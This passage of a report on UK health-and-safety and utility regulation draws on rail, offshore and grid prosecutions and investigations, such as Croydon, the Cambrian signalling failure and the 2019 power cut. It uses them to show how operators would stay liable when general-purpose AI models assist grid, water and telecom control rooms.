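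TfL and TOL both pleaded guilty. In *R (Office of Rail and Road) -v- (1) Transport for London*, the judge described their core failure as a joint one, because neither had carried out a risk assessment (Fraser, 2023). TOL's head of safety had thought it was not TOL's job to identify improvements to the infrastructure, because TOL did not control the infrastructure and could not follow the improvements through. The judge said this showed "an unacceptable attitude to life and limb". That approach also broke TOL's agreement with TfL, which required TOL to report on safety.

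The two companies had also mishandled a warning. Nine days before the accident, another driver took the same bend so fast that the tram's wheels lifted off the track. An injured passenger emailed TfL, which promptly passed the message to TOL. TOL only asked her for more details, and TfL did not follow up. The judge treated this as an aggravating factor for each company.

He was also unimpressed by TOL's argument that the whole tram industry had failed to appreciate the risk of a high-speed derailment. He doubted this, since Manchester's network had extra controls at six hazardous locations, and said that even if true it would not have reduced TOL's culpability. But he declined to criticise either company for not adopting technology that was not widely used in 2016. Better lighting, signs and visual cues could all have helped prevent the accident.

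TOL's position is fairly close to that of a company using an AI model it cannot alter. The hypothetical water company could not retrain the model behind its control-room assistant, but on the judge's reasoning it would still have to assess the danger, report faults to the supplier and make sure that somebody acted on them.

### When the operator and the contractor are both convicted

The rail regulator, ORR, has often obtained convictions against more than one company for the same accident. The examples below come from its list of health and safety convictions since April 2006, when it took over rail enforcement from HSE.

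| Accident | Operator's fine | Contractor's fine |
|---|---|---|
| Poor track maintenance derails a train, 2002 | Network Rail, £200,000 | Amey Rail, £300,000 |
| Defective safety device leads to electric shocks for two workers, 2005 | Network Rail, £120,000 | Jarvis Rail, £66,000 |
| Live rail electrocutes a contract cleaner at a depot, 2014 | Southeastern, £2.5 million | Wetton Cleaning Services, £1.1 million |

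In the 2005 case, the device had been out of action for at least 20 months, even though the fault had been found during several maintenance visits. Both companies knew about a defect but neither got it fixed, so knowing about it did not help them.

Suppliers of unsafe equipment can also be prosecuted when the railway operator is not. After a worker died in 2006 while using a defective mobile work platform outside Edinburgh Waverley station, the court fined LH Access Technology and Border Rail and Plant £240,000 each. ORR lists no conviction of Network Rail for that accident, and its entry does not explain how the two companies divided responsibility for the platform.

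### Offshore: Piper Alpha and Elgin

Nobody faced criminal charges over the Piper Alpha disaster, but the Elgin gas release in March 2012 led to a conviction. Gas escaped from a well on a North Sea platform operated by Total, and everyone on the platform and on the Rowan Viking, a contractor's drilling rig alongside it, had to leave. Total took more than seven weeks to stop the leak. It pleaded guilty at Aberdeen Sheriff Court in 2015, and the sheriff fined it £1.125 million.

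Total was the natural defendant because it operated the well, regardless of whose rig was working there. But Total pleaded guilty, so the court, as at Carmont, did not have to decide how far an operator can rely on specialist contractors. Elgin is therefore better evidence of whom prosecutors pursue than of what a court would accept as reasonable reliance.

### The Cambrian line: a wrong display and a failed check

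The 2017 Cambrian incident is the rail case most like an AI assistant giving a controller a confident wrong answer. The fullest account is *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB). RAIB investigates accidents to prevent more of them and does not assign blame or legal liability.

Since 2011, the Cambrian lines have used a pilot version of a European signalling system that replaces lineside signals with a screen in the driver's cab. Ansaldo STS, now part of Hitachi STS, supplied the system to Network Rail. A computer called the radio block centre sends each train its speed limit and how far it may go. Signallers enter temporary speed restrictions through a second system, GEST, which sends them to the radio block centre and displays the ones in force. In October 2017, seven restrictions were in force, all intended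 to give people at level crossings enough warning of a train.

The failure unfolded in four steps:

1. Just after 23:00 on 19 October, the radio block centre restarted itself after a conflict over a train's permission to move. Such restarts were a deliberate safety feature and happened 10 to 12 times a year.
2. The restart erased the temporary speed restrictions from the radio block centre's memory. GEST should have sent them again automatically, but it did not.
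3. GEST's screen wrongly showed all the restrictions as in force. Signallers were supposed to compare the screen with a printed list before restoring the service. Everything on the screen indicated that it was safe to continue, and trains were moving again by about 23:19.
4. Four trains ran without the restrictions the next morning. The fourth passed through a 30 km/h restriction near a level crossing at about 80 km/h, and its driver reported a fault.

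Nobody was hurt. The drivers of the first three trains had not reported anything wrong.

The specification required the system to manage train speeds to safety integrity level 4, the highest, which allows about one dangerous failure per billion hours. GEST was designed only to level 2. Ansaldo's designers relied on the signallers to make up the difference by checking the screen after each restart, but that check failed.

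That check could work only if the screen got its information by a different route from the one that loaded the restrictions, but a single part of GEST's software did both. When that part stopped, probably because of a corrupted database, the restrictions did not load and the screen kept showing the old data. GEST had automatic alarms on the communication links at either end, but not on the part that failed.

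The signallers could not have discovered this by comparing the screen with the printed list. The screen probably gave one clue during the restart, because in this kind of failure the green flags marking the restrictions reappear all at once instead of one by one. But the signallers were not required to watch for this, and RAIB found no evidence that they noticed anything unusual. A controller's check would be just as weak if an AI assistant reported that a pipe was isolated and the controller checked by asking the same assistant to display the valve records.

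**The supplier's safety evidence was flawed.** Ansaldo had recognised that GEST might display the wrong restrictions, and its safety requirements included one that the display always match the data in the radio block centre. But it never specified a separate data path for the display. Engineers in France wrote the software requirements and a team in Spain wrote the software. RAIB thought the Spanish team probably did not know that this separation was needed. The test assigned to the display requirement would not have revealed the problem, and Ansaldo could not produce any documented analysis of this type of failure.

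European standards provide for a safety case for a reusable product like GEST, separate from the safety case for the railway where it is installed. GEST did not have its own safety case. Ansaldo relied instead on documents from a French high-speed line that was going to use a similar version. The safety report for the Cambrian project stated that the French product met its safety requirements, but did not mention that its design was unfinished. The French project later switched, for operational reasons, to a type of memory that keeps speed restrictions after a restart. This unintentionally removed the weakness that remained in the Cambrian system.

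The independent safety assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, came close to finding the problem. It told Ansaldo that it had not seen a full independent assessment of the French version of GEST, and gave this point its most serious rating. Ansaldo replied that the French railway company, SNCF, had not required a product safety case, and sent SNCF's review of the whole French signalling system instead. Lloyd's Register Rail accepted this and closed the point. RAIB thought that if the assessor had asked for more, or left the point open, Network Rail's review panel might have demanded better evidence.

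The same thing could easily happen with a general-purpose model. A developer or integrator might give an operator a favourable assessment of an earlier version, or of the same model's use in another industry. That assessment could be competent and still miss a danger in the operator's control room.

The standards also required Network Rail, as the client, to help develop the requirements and review the safety evidence. It reviewed the evidence and countersigned the supplier's safety report, but missed the gaps. RAIB concluded that Network Rail should have recognised them.

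Network Rail knew it had little experience of the new technology, so it hired contract staff who had worked on similar projects, set up expert review groups and appointed the independent assessor. However, it did not ask the review groups or the assessor to examine GEST's detailed specifications critically, and RAIB considered that Network Rail probably lacked the experience and support to examine them rigorously itself. Nobody had the job of asking whether the signallers' check was independent.

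While restoring the service, staff deleted GEST's database and overwrote its event logs, because nobody had told them what to keep. RAIB therefore could not confirm that a corrupted database had caused the failure. Little of the original design information survived either, so Hitachi had to reverse-engineer its own software. An operator that does not record an AI assistant's version, inputs and answers could also have trouble finding the cause of an accident, and might struggle to prove in court that it had done enough.

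### What changed after the Cambrian incident, and who was prosecuted

RAIB recommended a mandatory procedure to help Network Rail act as a competent client for safety-critical software. RSSB responded with a new industry standard. Network Rail's licence requires it to follow this standard or an equivalent one, according to *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2023), a letter from ORR to RAIB. Most of the standard brought together practices that clients should already have been using but that had been spread across several documents.

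Hitachi also changed the system so that the restrictions survive a restart, and Network Rail has used the new version since May 2022. Stewart (2024), in a second letter of the same title, noted that tests had shown the 2017 failure could not recur. For its wider claim about the software, Network Rail relied mainly on evidence that Hitachi had followed established standards for developing railway software, because conventional tests cannot fully guarantee how software will behave. Developers of general-purpose models do not build them to those standards, so an operator could not make the same argument for an AI assistant.

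ORR's list contains no conviction of Network Rail or the supplier over the Cambrian incident. The lack of injuries would not have ruled out a prosecution under section 3. But the list leaves out cases that ORR considered and decided not to bring, so it does not show why ORR did not prosecute. RAIB's findings have never been tested in a criminal court, and they do not establish that either company broke the law.

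### East Farleigh: when a software score was not enough

ORR obtained a conviction in a case about reliance on a software tool. In April 2015, a signaller was closing the gates by hand at a level crossing at East Farleigh in Kent when a car failed to stop. The gate hit him and broke his neck. He had warned about the danger from cars hours earlier, according to KentOnline's *£200k fine for Network Rail after man suffers broken neck*.

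Network Rail had assessed the crossing with ALCRM, a program that gives level crossings a risk score. ORR (2022) found that someone had entered the wrong traffic figures, which made the score inaccurate, and that the program's algorithms did not cover the risk to signallers. Even with the right figures, the score would not have reflected the danger that injured this man, although staff knew that drivers often tried to swerve around the gates.

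Network Rail pleaded not guilty. After a three-week trial, the jury convicted it of failing to make a suitable and sufficient risk assessment, but could not agree on a second charge under section 2 of the 1974 Act. The judge fined it £200,000. ORR concluded that ALCRM "alone did not constitute a suitable and sufficient risk assessment".

ALCRM is much simpler than a language model, but the same reasoning applies. An operator that used an AI model to help write a risk assessment would still have to ask what the model had left out, and the people who do the job would often be best able to answer.

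### How the 2016 guideline sets a fine

Since February 2016, judges in England and Wales have used a Sentencing Council guideline for health and safety offences. They assess how far the company fell short of the proper standard, then how serious and how likely the harm was. The company's turnover determines the range of fines. Judges then adjust the fine for aggravating and mitigating factors and the company's means, and finally reduce it if the company pleaded guilty.

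The Croydon fines show how much turnover affects the size of a fine. Fraser placed both companies in the highest harm category and found high culpability in both cases.

| | TfL | TOL |
|---|---|---|
| Size under the guideline | Very large (turnover £9.3 billion) | Medium (turnover £10–50 million) |
| Guideline range | None set; £1.5–6 million for a large company | £600,000–£2.5 million |
| Fine before the guilty plea | £15 million | £6 million |
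| Final fine | £10 million | £4 million |

The judge found more aggravating features in TOL's conduct than in TfL's, yet TOL paid less than half as much. He said the difference arose solely from how the guideline treats turnover. The size of a fine is therefore a poor guide to a company's share of the blame. If a court convicted a large water company and a small AI integrator over the same accident, the water company could pay far more even if the integrator had behaved worse.

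The guideline does not apply directly in Scotland, but Lord Matthews used it in the Carmont case to cross-check the fine he had in mind.

Fines have risen a great deal. The median entry on ORR's list is £100,000 for 2006 to 2015 and £1.4 million for 2022 to April 2026. Only 3 of the 53 entries in the earlier period reach £1 million, compared with 9 of the 15 in the later one. Some entries combine the fines of several companies, and the mix of accidents differs between the periods, so the whole increase cannot be attributed to the guideline. But fines for similar accidents also rose. Network Rail paid £1 million in 2012 over the deaths of two teenage girls at a station crossing in Elsenham, Essex, and £4 million in September 2016 over the death of one woman at a crossing in Suffolk.

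### What the record can and cannot tell an AI user

ORR's list has 99 entries over 20 years, or about five a year, and some entries cover several companies. It includes only convictions, so it can't be used to calculate a conviction rate. Formal notices are also rare. In 2024–25, ORR issued four improvement notices, which order a company to put a problem right, and no prohibition notices, which stop an activity. Prosecutions have continued since the list's last entry. Gordons LLP's *Network Rail convicted of health and safety offence and fined £1.2 million* (2026) describes how a wall collapsed at Rugby station and seriously injured a pedestrian. Network Rail pleaded guilty. It was responsible for the wall but had failed to identify it in its records.

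Of the 15 entries from 2022 to April 2026, 14 are guilty pleas. A company that pleads guilty early can cut its fine by a third, as TfL and TOL did, and avoids a long trial. Juries therefore seldom consider whether an operator's trust in its supplier was reasonable. Judges usually hear about the supplier in mitigation, after the operator has admitted that it could have done more.

None of the entries mentions AI, and very few involve automation. Serco paid £450,000 in 2010 for failing to ensure that automatic trains on London's Docklands Light Railway did not hit people on the track. Nearly all the rest concern familiar physical dangers such as live rails, falls, moving trains and badly maintained track. A court hearing a case about an AI assistant would therefore have many examples of operators that failed to check a contractor's work, but almost none to help it decide how much checking is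 enough when the supplier has provided a model.

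## Where are general-purpose models used in grid, water and telecom operations?

The best-documented uses of general-purpose models in British industry are writing safety documents and searching text. Grid control rooms use AI too, but the systems operators have described in most detail are forecasting and optimisation tools, each built for one job. Some companies are also developing agents, models that can carry out a series of actions through other software.

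### Older machine learning

Energy companies used machine learning well before they had language models. A forecasting model uses numbers such as temperature and cloud cover to predict another number, such as tomorrow's solar output. A fault-detection model compares readings from a pump or transformer with their normal pattern. The operator can measure how often either kind is wrong by comparing its output with what happened.

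The National Energy System Operator (NESO) balances electricity supply and demand in Great Britain. The British start-up Open Climate Fix halved NESO's solar forecasting errors by combining weather forecasts, satellite images and live readings from solar panels. Xinhua's *Britain looks to AI to advance clean energy transition* (2026) puts the saving at £30 million a year on reserve, the standby power that NESO pays for in case a forecast is wrong. National Grid and other network companies are also developing a shared model, still in trials, that examines images of their equipment.

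A general-purpose model might summarise a shift log, answer a question about a procedure and draft an instruction to a repair crew in the same hour. No single error rate covers all these tasks. Companies and journalists also call other kinds of system "AI", so an announcement about AI in a control room may not involve language models.

### A scale of autonomy

A duty-holder can most usefully sort these uses by what stands between the model's output and the equipment. The examples below come from the hypothetical water company.

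| Level | What stands between the output and the equipment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting and search | Staff read the text and do the work themselves, usually later | The model summarises maintenance records for an engineer who is planning next month's repairs |
| Advice | A controller decides what to do during live operations | The model tells a controller that a main is isolated |
| Approval | A person must accept a specific action before the software carries it out | The model proposes closing a valve and waits for a click |
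| Unsupervised action | Only automatic limits and alarms | The model closes the valve |

The levels describe how a company uses a model, so one company could use the same model at all four. Even drafting can cause harm, because a risk assessment that misses a hazard can lead to an injury, as at East Farleigh. The approval level also depends on whether the person has enough time and information to refuse, and on the grid that time can run out quickly.

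### NESO's control room and the Volta programme

NESO's controllers tell power stations, wind farms and batteries when to raise or lower their output. According to the UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026), the number of these instructions rose tenfold between December 2023 and June 2025, to over 200,000. If that is a monthly total, as the comparison of two months suggests, NESO was sending one about every 13 seconds on average.

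The government presents the increase as a sign of a more complicated grid, with many small and variable sources of power. NESO's software probably also contributed. NESO (2025) lists "bulk dispatch" among the functions of its newer balancing platform, and software that instructs many batteries at once makes such numbers possible. This is conventional automation, but if a general-purpose model proposed instructions at that rate, a controller could not consider each one properly, and the approval level would in practice become unsupervised action.

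Volta is NESO's programme to build a new dispatch system. Conference slides published by ERRA (2026), an association of energy regulators, set out its main parts:

- forecasting models that adapt as new data arrives
- tools for exploring many possible future states of the grid
- optimisers that plan across linked periods of time
- displays and decision support for control-room staff
- monitoring of how well the optimiser performed

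The optimisers have to link time periods because a decision now limits later choices. For example, a battery that discharges at four o'clock may have no charge left for the evening peak.

NESO is developing the central part, the Grand Optimiser, with Tapestry, an energy project at Alphabet's innovation lab, X. It has also brought in the University of Oxford and IBM to work on a real-time predictor, and the Smith Institute, a mathematics consultancy, to help verify and validate the new tools.

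Much of Volta is still in development. NESO's *Volta* describes one part, a £1 million project for a scheduling adviser, which began in May 2025 and was due to end in February 2026. The adviser is meant to help decide which generating units to run, from a day to a few hours ahead. A separate NESO roadmap covers changes to its scheduling and dispatch tools through to 2028.

NESO says Volta helps its staff compare scenarios and make better decisions, which places it at the advice level for now. A dispatch optimiser does not need a language model, and the parts of Volta that NESO describes are mathematical tools for one industry. Volta is therefore weak evidence that a general-purpose model helps to run the British grid, though it is good evidence that a grid operator is relying more on AI suppliers.

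### Other grid companies

National Grid, which owns the high-voltage network in England and Wales, has a use for generative AI in office work such as drafting and search. Think Digital Partners' *National Grid turns to AI to tackle cyber risk and regulatory complexity* (2026) describes how the technology could read thousands of updates on software development and operational systems, then flag the most significant problems for staff to investigate. The weak point is that staff who no longer read every update may never see a problem the model fails to flag.

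In the United States, the grid operator PJM and the utility Duke Energy use AI to speed up parts of interconnection, the process of connecting new power plants to the grid. Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* reports that both have had some success. This is planning work rather than control-room work, so an engineer has time to find a mistake before a new plant starts up.

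Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding tools to manage grid operations, support operators in real time and speed up connection studies. This funding does not mean that any control room uses the tools. State regulators are also paying attention to the AI that utilities already have. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, reports regulators' warning that the increasing use of AI to manage utilities creates new risks for critical infrastructure.

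### What Lucy Yu found in the electricity networks

Lucy Yu, the British government's AI Champion for Clean Energy, has carried out the broadest recent review of AI in the country's electricity networks. Her *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (Yu, 2026) drew on four roundtables, more than 40 discussions with experts, and about 80 submissions to two surveys, one for technology providers and researchers and one for utilities and network companies.

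She found companies using AI to control the grid, maintain equipment, plan new infrastructure and run energy markets. But she called its application "partial rather than systemic", and many promising tools had not got beyond trials. She judged that autonomous grid operation was neither mature nor commonplace anywhere in the world. In her interim findings, she does not separate general-purpose models from older machine learning, so readers cannot tell from them how many of these tools contain a language model.

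Tools stay in trials partly because the benefits often spread across the whole electricity system, while one company bears the costs and risks. The duty-holder approach adds to that imbalance. If an AI tool lets a network run closer to its limits, customers everywhere may pay less, but the company that installed the tool could be prosecuted if someone is hurt.

The final review, Yu (2026), in *AI deployment in electricity networks*, came out in September and includes recommendations on governance for increasing autonomy. According to Xinhua, it recommends using continuous assessments of how likely and how serious different disruptions are to run the grid by 2035 and to plan it by 2036. At present, engineers prepare for fixed worst cases. The change could save money because fewer precautions would be needed on days when the danger is low.

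It would also make safety depend more on the estimates. An AI system that underestimated the chance of a fault could lead NESO to hold too little reserve, even if every controller followed the procedure. Yu also recommends a national centre to help test AI tools and introduce them across the network. The centre's tests might give operators better evidence than a supplier's own.

The government's *Vision*, published on the same day as the review, describes a more distant possibility. In a scenario it calls "deliberately stretching", AI agents represent every asset on the system and coordinate continuously. Today a person might order a wind farm to reduce its output when the network is congested. In the scenario, agents for the wind farm, nearby batteries and customers would prevent the congestion.

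The UK government does not predict this future, but it identifies a problem that could arise much earlier: a controller might remain formally responsible for the network while the AI has a more complete view of it than any person. The document suggests introducing such systems in stages and running them in "shadow operation", where the AI makes decisions without carrying them out, so that staff can compare its choices with their own before giving it any control.

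### Water and telecoms

The evidence on water is thin. Southern Water, which serves part of southern England, began working with the software company FYLD in 2023 to improve its risk assessments. Make Difference Media's *How AI is already predicting and preventing harm at Southern Water* quotes a manager who worried that staff treated the earlier paper forms as a box-ticking exercise. FYLD's product uses AI, but the account does not show that it uses a language model, and the work described concerns safety at work sites, not the control of pumps and valves.

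The case is still relevant because a risk assessment often determines what precautions a crew takes. On the scale above, using a tool to help write an assessment before work starts is drafting, while consulting a tool at the site is closer to advice. One company's experience cannot show how many other water companies use general-purpose models, or whether any use one to tell a crew that a main is safe to open.

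Telecom companies have been more willing to talk about agents. In 2025, Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud announced RAN Guardian, an agent built with Google's Gemini models to monitor Deutsche Telekom's mobile network, detect problems and take corrective action. The companies aim to reach the approval level or beyond, but the announcement does not establish how many corrections the agent makes on the live network without an engineer's consent.

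A model's output can often take effect more directly in a telecom network than in a water system. Many mobile network settings are in software, so an agent with the right permissions can change them in seconds. At a water company, someone may still have to drive to a valve and turn it, which gives them a chance to notice that something is wrong.

### HSE's study of 247 industrial uses

HSE has collected a wider but older set of examples. *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 247 uses of AI in 14 sectors. Of these, 150 came from an anonymous online survey between August and November 2024, mostly on LinkedIn, and HSE staff contributed the rest. Whittaker's *How is AI used in the Health and Safety Executive's regulated sectors* gives a total of over 250 for the report HSE published in May 2025, but that figure includes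 potential uses.

Writing health and safety documents was the most common specific use, at 25.1% of the examples. Generative AI accounted for 61.5% of that writing and 93.3% of the cases in which companies produced training material. Controlling vehicles, machinery and industrial processes made up 21.0% of all uses, and older machine learning was much more common there. An automated classifier sorted the examples and was right about 85% of the time in a sample the researchers checked, so small differences between categories mean little.

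One company in the database used OpenAI's GPT-4 model to write safety documents. It reported accuracy of more than 90% but gave no details of how it tested this. If accuracy means the share of documents without mistakes, nearly one in ten could contain a mistake. The company said that managers rigorously analysed every document and that it did not use the model for high-risk operations.

Its plans are more worrying. Within three years, it hoped to extend its use of AI to inspections, permits and real-time hazard detection. Permits to work were among the systems that failed on Piper Alpha, and Octel was convicted partly because its permit process was perfunctory. A model that drafts a permit for an engineer to check is still at the drafting level, but its text plays a much larger role if a crew treats the permit as proof that a pipe is safe.

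Other companies told HSE that staff were already using language models to get live answers to health and safety questions, which is close to what the hypothetical control-room assistant does. But the study provides little evidence of how common this is in the three sectors. Most of the examples came from logistics, construction and manufacturing, and HSE's classification had a category for utilities but none for telecoms. The people who chose to answer a survey about AI may also use it more than most.

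### How a model can arrive inside a vendor's product

An operator can start using a general-purpose model without deciding to buy one. Suppose the water company has subscribed for years to a program that stores its maintenance records:

1. The vendor adds a "smart search" box in a routine update. The box sends each question to a developer's model over the internet.
2. Engineers use it to find old job reports, and it works well.
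3. A controller asks it during a shift whether a particular valve is shut.
4. The developer replaces the model with a newer version. The search box looks exactly the same.

In the third step, the model goes from search to advice, although nobody has changed the software. Nobody at the water company thought of the update as a new system, so nobody carried out a risk assessment, but the company's duty still applies.

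HSE's study offers some indirect evidence that buyers miss this kind of change. Between 6% and 11% of answers about the type of technology in each broad category were "don't know", rising to 23.5% for computer vision. Chambers and colleagues suggest that many customers buy complete camera systems without realising that they contain a neural network. Some respondents may have known that the product used AI but not which kind, so the figures don't measure how many language models go unnoticed. An added language model may be easier to miss than a camera system, because a vendor can add it to existing software overnight without anyone installing new equipment.

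Several vendors may also build on the same developer's model. An operator could then buy its maintenance software and its control-room assistant from different companies and believe that one independently checks the other, when both would make the same mistake. *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector*, a consultation on good practice guidance by the energy regulator Ofgem, could prompt more operators to ask what is inside the products they buy.

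### What is known about accidents

It is unclear how often general-purpose models have contributed to accidents or outages in these sectors. HSE's study cannot provide a figure, because its seven survey questions covered benefits, difficulties and potential risks, but not whether an AI system had caused an accident or a near miss. Respondents worried about staff trusting AI too much, losing their own skills and acting on safety assessments that missed a hazard, but they were mostly describing what might happen.

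Accident records may not help much either. If a controller wrongly tells a crew that a main is isolated, the company's report may record the mistake as the controller's. The assistant would appear in the report only if the controller mentioned it or the company had kept the questions and answers. Some respondents also pointed out that accidents are hard to investigate when nobody can explain how the AI reached its decision. The UK government expects investigations to get harder as AI systems interact, because an accident might then result from many small automated decisions, none of them obviously wrong.

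## What duties do grid, water and telecom operators already carry, and how have they been enforced?

Grid, water and telecom companies have the same duty as any other employer to protect people from injury "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP). Supply failures mostly fall under different laws, with different standards and regulators. An operator whose AI model contributed to a power cut could face a very different case from one whose model contributed to an injury, even if both models made the same kind of mistake.

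One wrong answer from the assistant could lead three regulators to investigate the hypothetical water company. If a repair crew opened a pressurised main on the assistant's advice, HSE could investigate the danger to the crew. If dirt got into the pipe and customers fell ill, the Drinking Water Inspectorate, which regulates water quality in England and Wales, could prosecute the company over the state of the water. If a town had no water for a day, the case would go to Ofwat, the economic regulator.

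### The main laws side by side

| Law | Harm covered | Standard | Who is bound | Defence | Regulator | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* | Risk of injury or ill health | SFAIRP | Every employer | Proving that it was not reasonably practicable to do more | HSE; ORR on railways | Unlimited fine; prison for individuals |
| *Electricity Safety, Quality and Continuity Regulations 2002* | Danger and interruption of supply | Mostly SFAIRP | Generators and network companies, among others | Part of the standard | HSE for safety; the energy department for continuity | Unlimited fine in England and Wales |
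| *Electricity Act 1989* and licence conditions | A badly run network; unfair treatment of customers | Varies by condition | Licence holders | Depends on the condition | Ofgem | 10% of turnover |
| *Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018* | Failures of the systems behind an essential service | Appropriate and proportionate measures | Larger energy and water companies, among others | Part of the standard | Ofgem and the energy department; Drinking Water Inspectorate | £17 million |
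| *Water Industry Act 1991*, section 70 | Water unfit for human consumption | No fault needed | Water companies and other employers concerned in the supply | All reasonable steps and all due diligence | Drinking Water Inspectorate | Unlimited fine |
| *Water Industry Act 1991*, section 37, and licence conditions | Inadequate or interrupted supply | An efficient and economical system | Water companies | Depends on the condition | Ofwat | 10% of turnover |
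| *Communications Act 2003*, as amended in 2021 | Anything that compromises a network's availability, performance or security | Appropriate and proportionate measures | Public telecom providers | Part of the standard | Ofcom | 10% of turnover, or £100,000 a day while a breach continues |

The difference between "reasonably practicable" and "appropriate and proportionate" could decide whether an operator has to pay for a precaution, because network security laws have no equivalent of SFAIRP's gross disproportion test. If a second check on an AI assistant's advice cost £30,000 and prevented £5,000 worth of expected injuries, the operator would probably have to introduce it, but if it prevented £5,000 worth of expected disruption instead, the operator could fairly argue that the cost was disproportionate.

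A duty to run an "economical" system can be a reason against taking a precaution, because customers pay for precautions through their bills. Ofgem and Ofwat have to consider those bills as well as reliability, whereas HSE does not have to keep water or electricity cheap.

Loss of supply can also cause injury. A power cut can endanger someone who uses a ventilator at home, and a telephone failure can delay an ambulance. Section 3 of the 1974 Act can cover some of these dangers, but HSE generally leaves a matter to another regulator with more specific powers. In the supply failures described below, the sector regulators took the lead.

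### Three layers of duty on the electricity grid

The 2002 Regulations are the main exception to the split between injury and loss of supply. They require generators and network companies to construct, install, protect, use and maintain their equipment in a way that prevents both danger and interruption of supply, so far as is reasonably practicable. Network companies must also limit, so far as is reasonably practicable, how many customers lose power when a fault occurs.

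These rules are about equipment, so they would fairly easily cover a badly configured AI system that switched circuits by itself. It is less clear whether they would cover a controller who made a poor decision on an AI assistant's advice. A prosecutor could argue that the decision was part of how the company "used" its equipment, but that argument seems to be untested.

The second layer is the licence. A company needs one to generate, transmit, distribute or supply electricity, unless the activity is exempt. Some licence conditions specify exactly what the company must do, while others set a broad outcome, such as treating customers fairly, and let the company decide how to achieve it. A broad condition can apply to an AI system without mentioning AI, much as the general duties in the 1974 Act do.

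Third, the 2018 Regulations apply to operators of essential services, including electricity network companies that serve more than 250,000 customers. Operators must take appropriate and proportionate measures to manage risks to the network and information systems behind those services, and to limit the effect of any incident. If an incident significantly disrupts the service, they must report it within 72 hours. Attacks are the main concern, but an accidental failure can also count as an incident.

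Parliament is close to amending these Regulations. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require a first notification within 24 hours and a full report within 72, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The Bill would also cover significant incidents that compromised a system without interrupting the service. An operator might then have to report tampering with its AI assistant, even if a controller noticed before acting on a false answer.

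The Bill is not yet law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords are due to take it up again on 7 December. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment the government added in October to help it learn how cyber security incidents involving AI occur. The details will come in later regulations, after consultation with industry. The Bill would also give regulators new powers over critical suppliers.

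### Ofgem's guidance on AI

Ofgem's guidance, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026), states that an organisation "cannot outsource responsibility or accountability" for safety or security, whatever arrangements it makes to buy services and components. The guidance describes this as a well-established principle and also applies it to fairness and environmental sustainability.

Ofgem also says that if an AI system causes a company to break its licence conditions or other rules, the use of AI "does not excuse or mitigate breach". Companies must therefore have processes, systems and governance that prevent breaches. Ofgem can impose a penalty of up to 10% of a company's turnover, and can also order it to compensate consumers and put the breach right.

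This looks harsher than the criminal law, under which reasonable reliance on a specialist can help to show that an employer did enough. But an operator needs an excuse only if it has breached its duty. If the duty requires only proportionate measures, the operator could argue that it met the duty by choosing its supplier carefully, testing the product and keeping an independent check, even though the AI failed. It could not argue that it was less to blame simply because an AI system made the mistake.

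Ofgem accepts that nobody can fully test or explain an AI system. It recognises that companies using AI may have had little say in its design and may rely heavily on what the developer tells them. It wants contracts to state who bears which risks and liabilities, and it expects users to have access to information about what the AI is, how it can fail and what controls it needs. Contract terms could help an operator recover money from an integrator, but the licence duty would stay with the operator.

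When an operator cannot see how an AI system works internally, Ofgem suggests testing it, putting controls around it and, where necessary, checking its output against good data or expert knowledge. The operator must then decide whether it can tolerate the remaining uncertainty. Ofgem expects much of the reliability to come from the wider system, including the people and conventional equipment around the AI.

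The guidance describes good practice but is not law, and the statutes and licences prevail if they conflict with it. Ofgem may consider a company's adherence to recognised AI standards when it assesses compliance, but following them does not guarantee that the company will avoid a penalty. Ofgem's enforcement record so far includes a prominent case about control software but none about a general-purpose model.

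### The power cut of 9 August 2019

At 4:52 on a Friday afternoon, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Protective equipment cleared the fault in about a tenth of a second, as it should have. The grid would normally have coped, but generators far from the strike then reduced their output or shut down:

1. About 150 megawatts (MW) of small generators disconnected when they sensed the disturbance.
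2. The Hornsea One wind farm in the North Sea fell from 799 MW to 62 MW almost at once.
3. The Little Barford gas power station began to shut down, losing 641 MW over the next minute and a half or so.
4. The grid's frequency fell rapidly, which caused roughly another 350 MW of small generators to disconnect.

Altogether, the grid lost nearly 1,900 MW. The electricity system operator, then part of National Grid, was holding about 1,000 MW of backup, enough to cover the largest single loss it expected. The frequency dropped from its normal 50 hertz (Hz) to 48.8 Hz, at which point automatic equipment cut off about 1.1 million customers to save the rest of the system. The network companies reconnected these customers within about 45 minutes.

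At Hornsea, the fault was in the software that controlled how the turbines responded to a change in voltage. After the lightning strike, the controllers caused an electrical oscillation, and the turbines shut down automatically. The wind farm's developer, Ørsted, told the system operator that the turbines had been using the manufacturer's standard settings. Ørsted updated the software soon afterwards.

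Ofgem closed its investigation in January 2020 with voluntary payments instead of formal penalties. Hornsea One and RWE, the owner of Little Barford, each paid £4.5 million because their generators had not stayed connected. UK Power Networks, a local network company, paid £1.5 million for starting to reconnect customers before the system operator asked it to. The money went to a fund that supports energy consumers.

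As the licence holder, Hornsea One had to keep its generator connected through a routine fault. It had relied on the turbine manufacturer's settings, but Ofgem still dealt with Hornsea One rather than the manufacturer. The case ended in an agreement, so no court considered whether Hornsea One could reasonably have found the software problem earlier. An operator that bought an AI controller and left it on its default settings would be in a similar position.

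The railway had a separate software problem. About 60 trains from two fleets that Siemens had built for Govia Thameslink Railway (GTR) shut down when the frequency fell below 49 Hz, although GTR's specification required them to keep running for short periods at frequencies as low as 48.5 Hz. Drivers could restart about half of them. The others had a newer version of the software, which locked the train until a technician could clear the lock, so some passengers were stuck for hours after the power returned.

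ORR's investigation led to recommendations about train settings but no fine for GTR. This is one of the few cases in which an operator had written a clear requirement and the supplier's product had not met it. The case does not establish that a good specification is a defence, because ORR was not ruling on a prosecution. It shows that a software update can change what happens in an emergency without visibly changing the daily service.

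### The North Hyde substation fire

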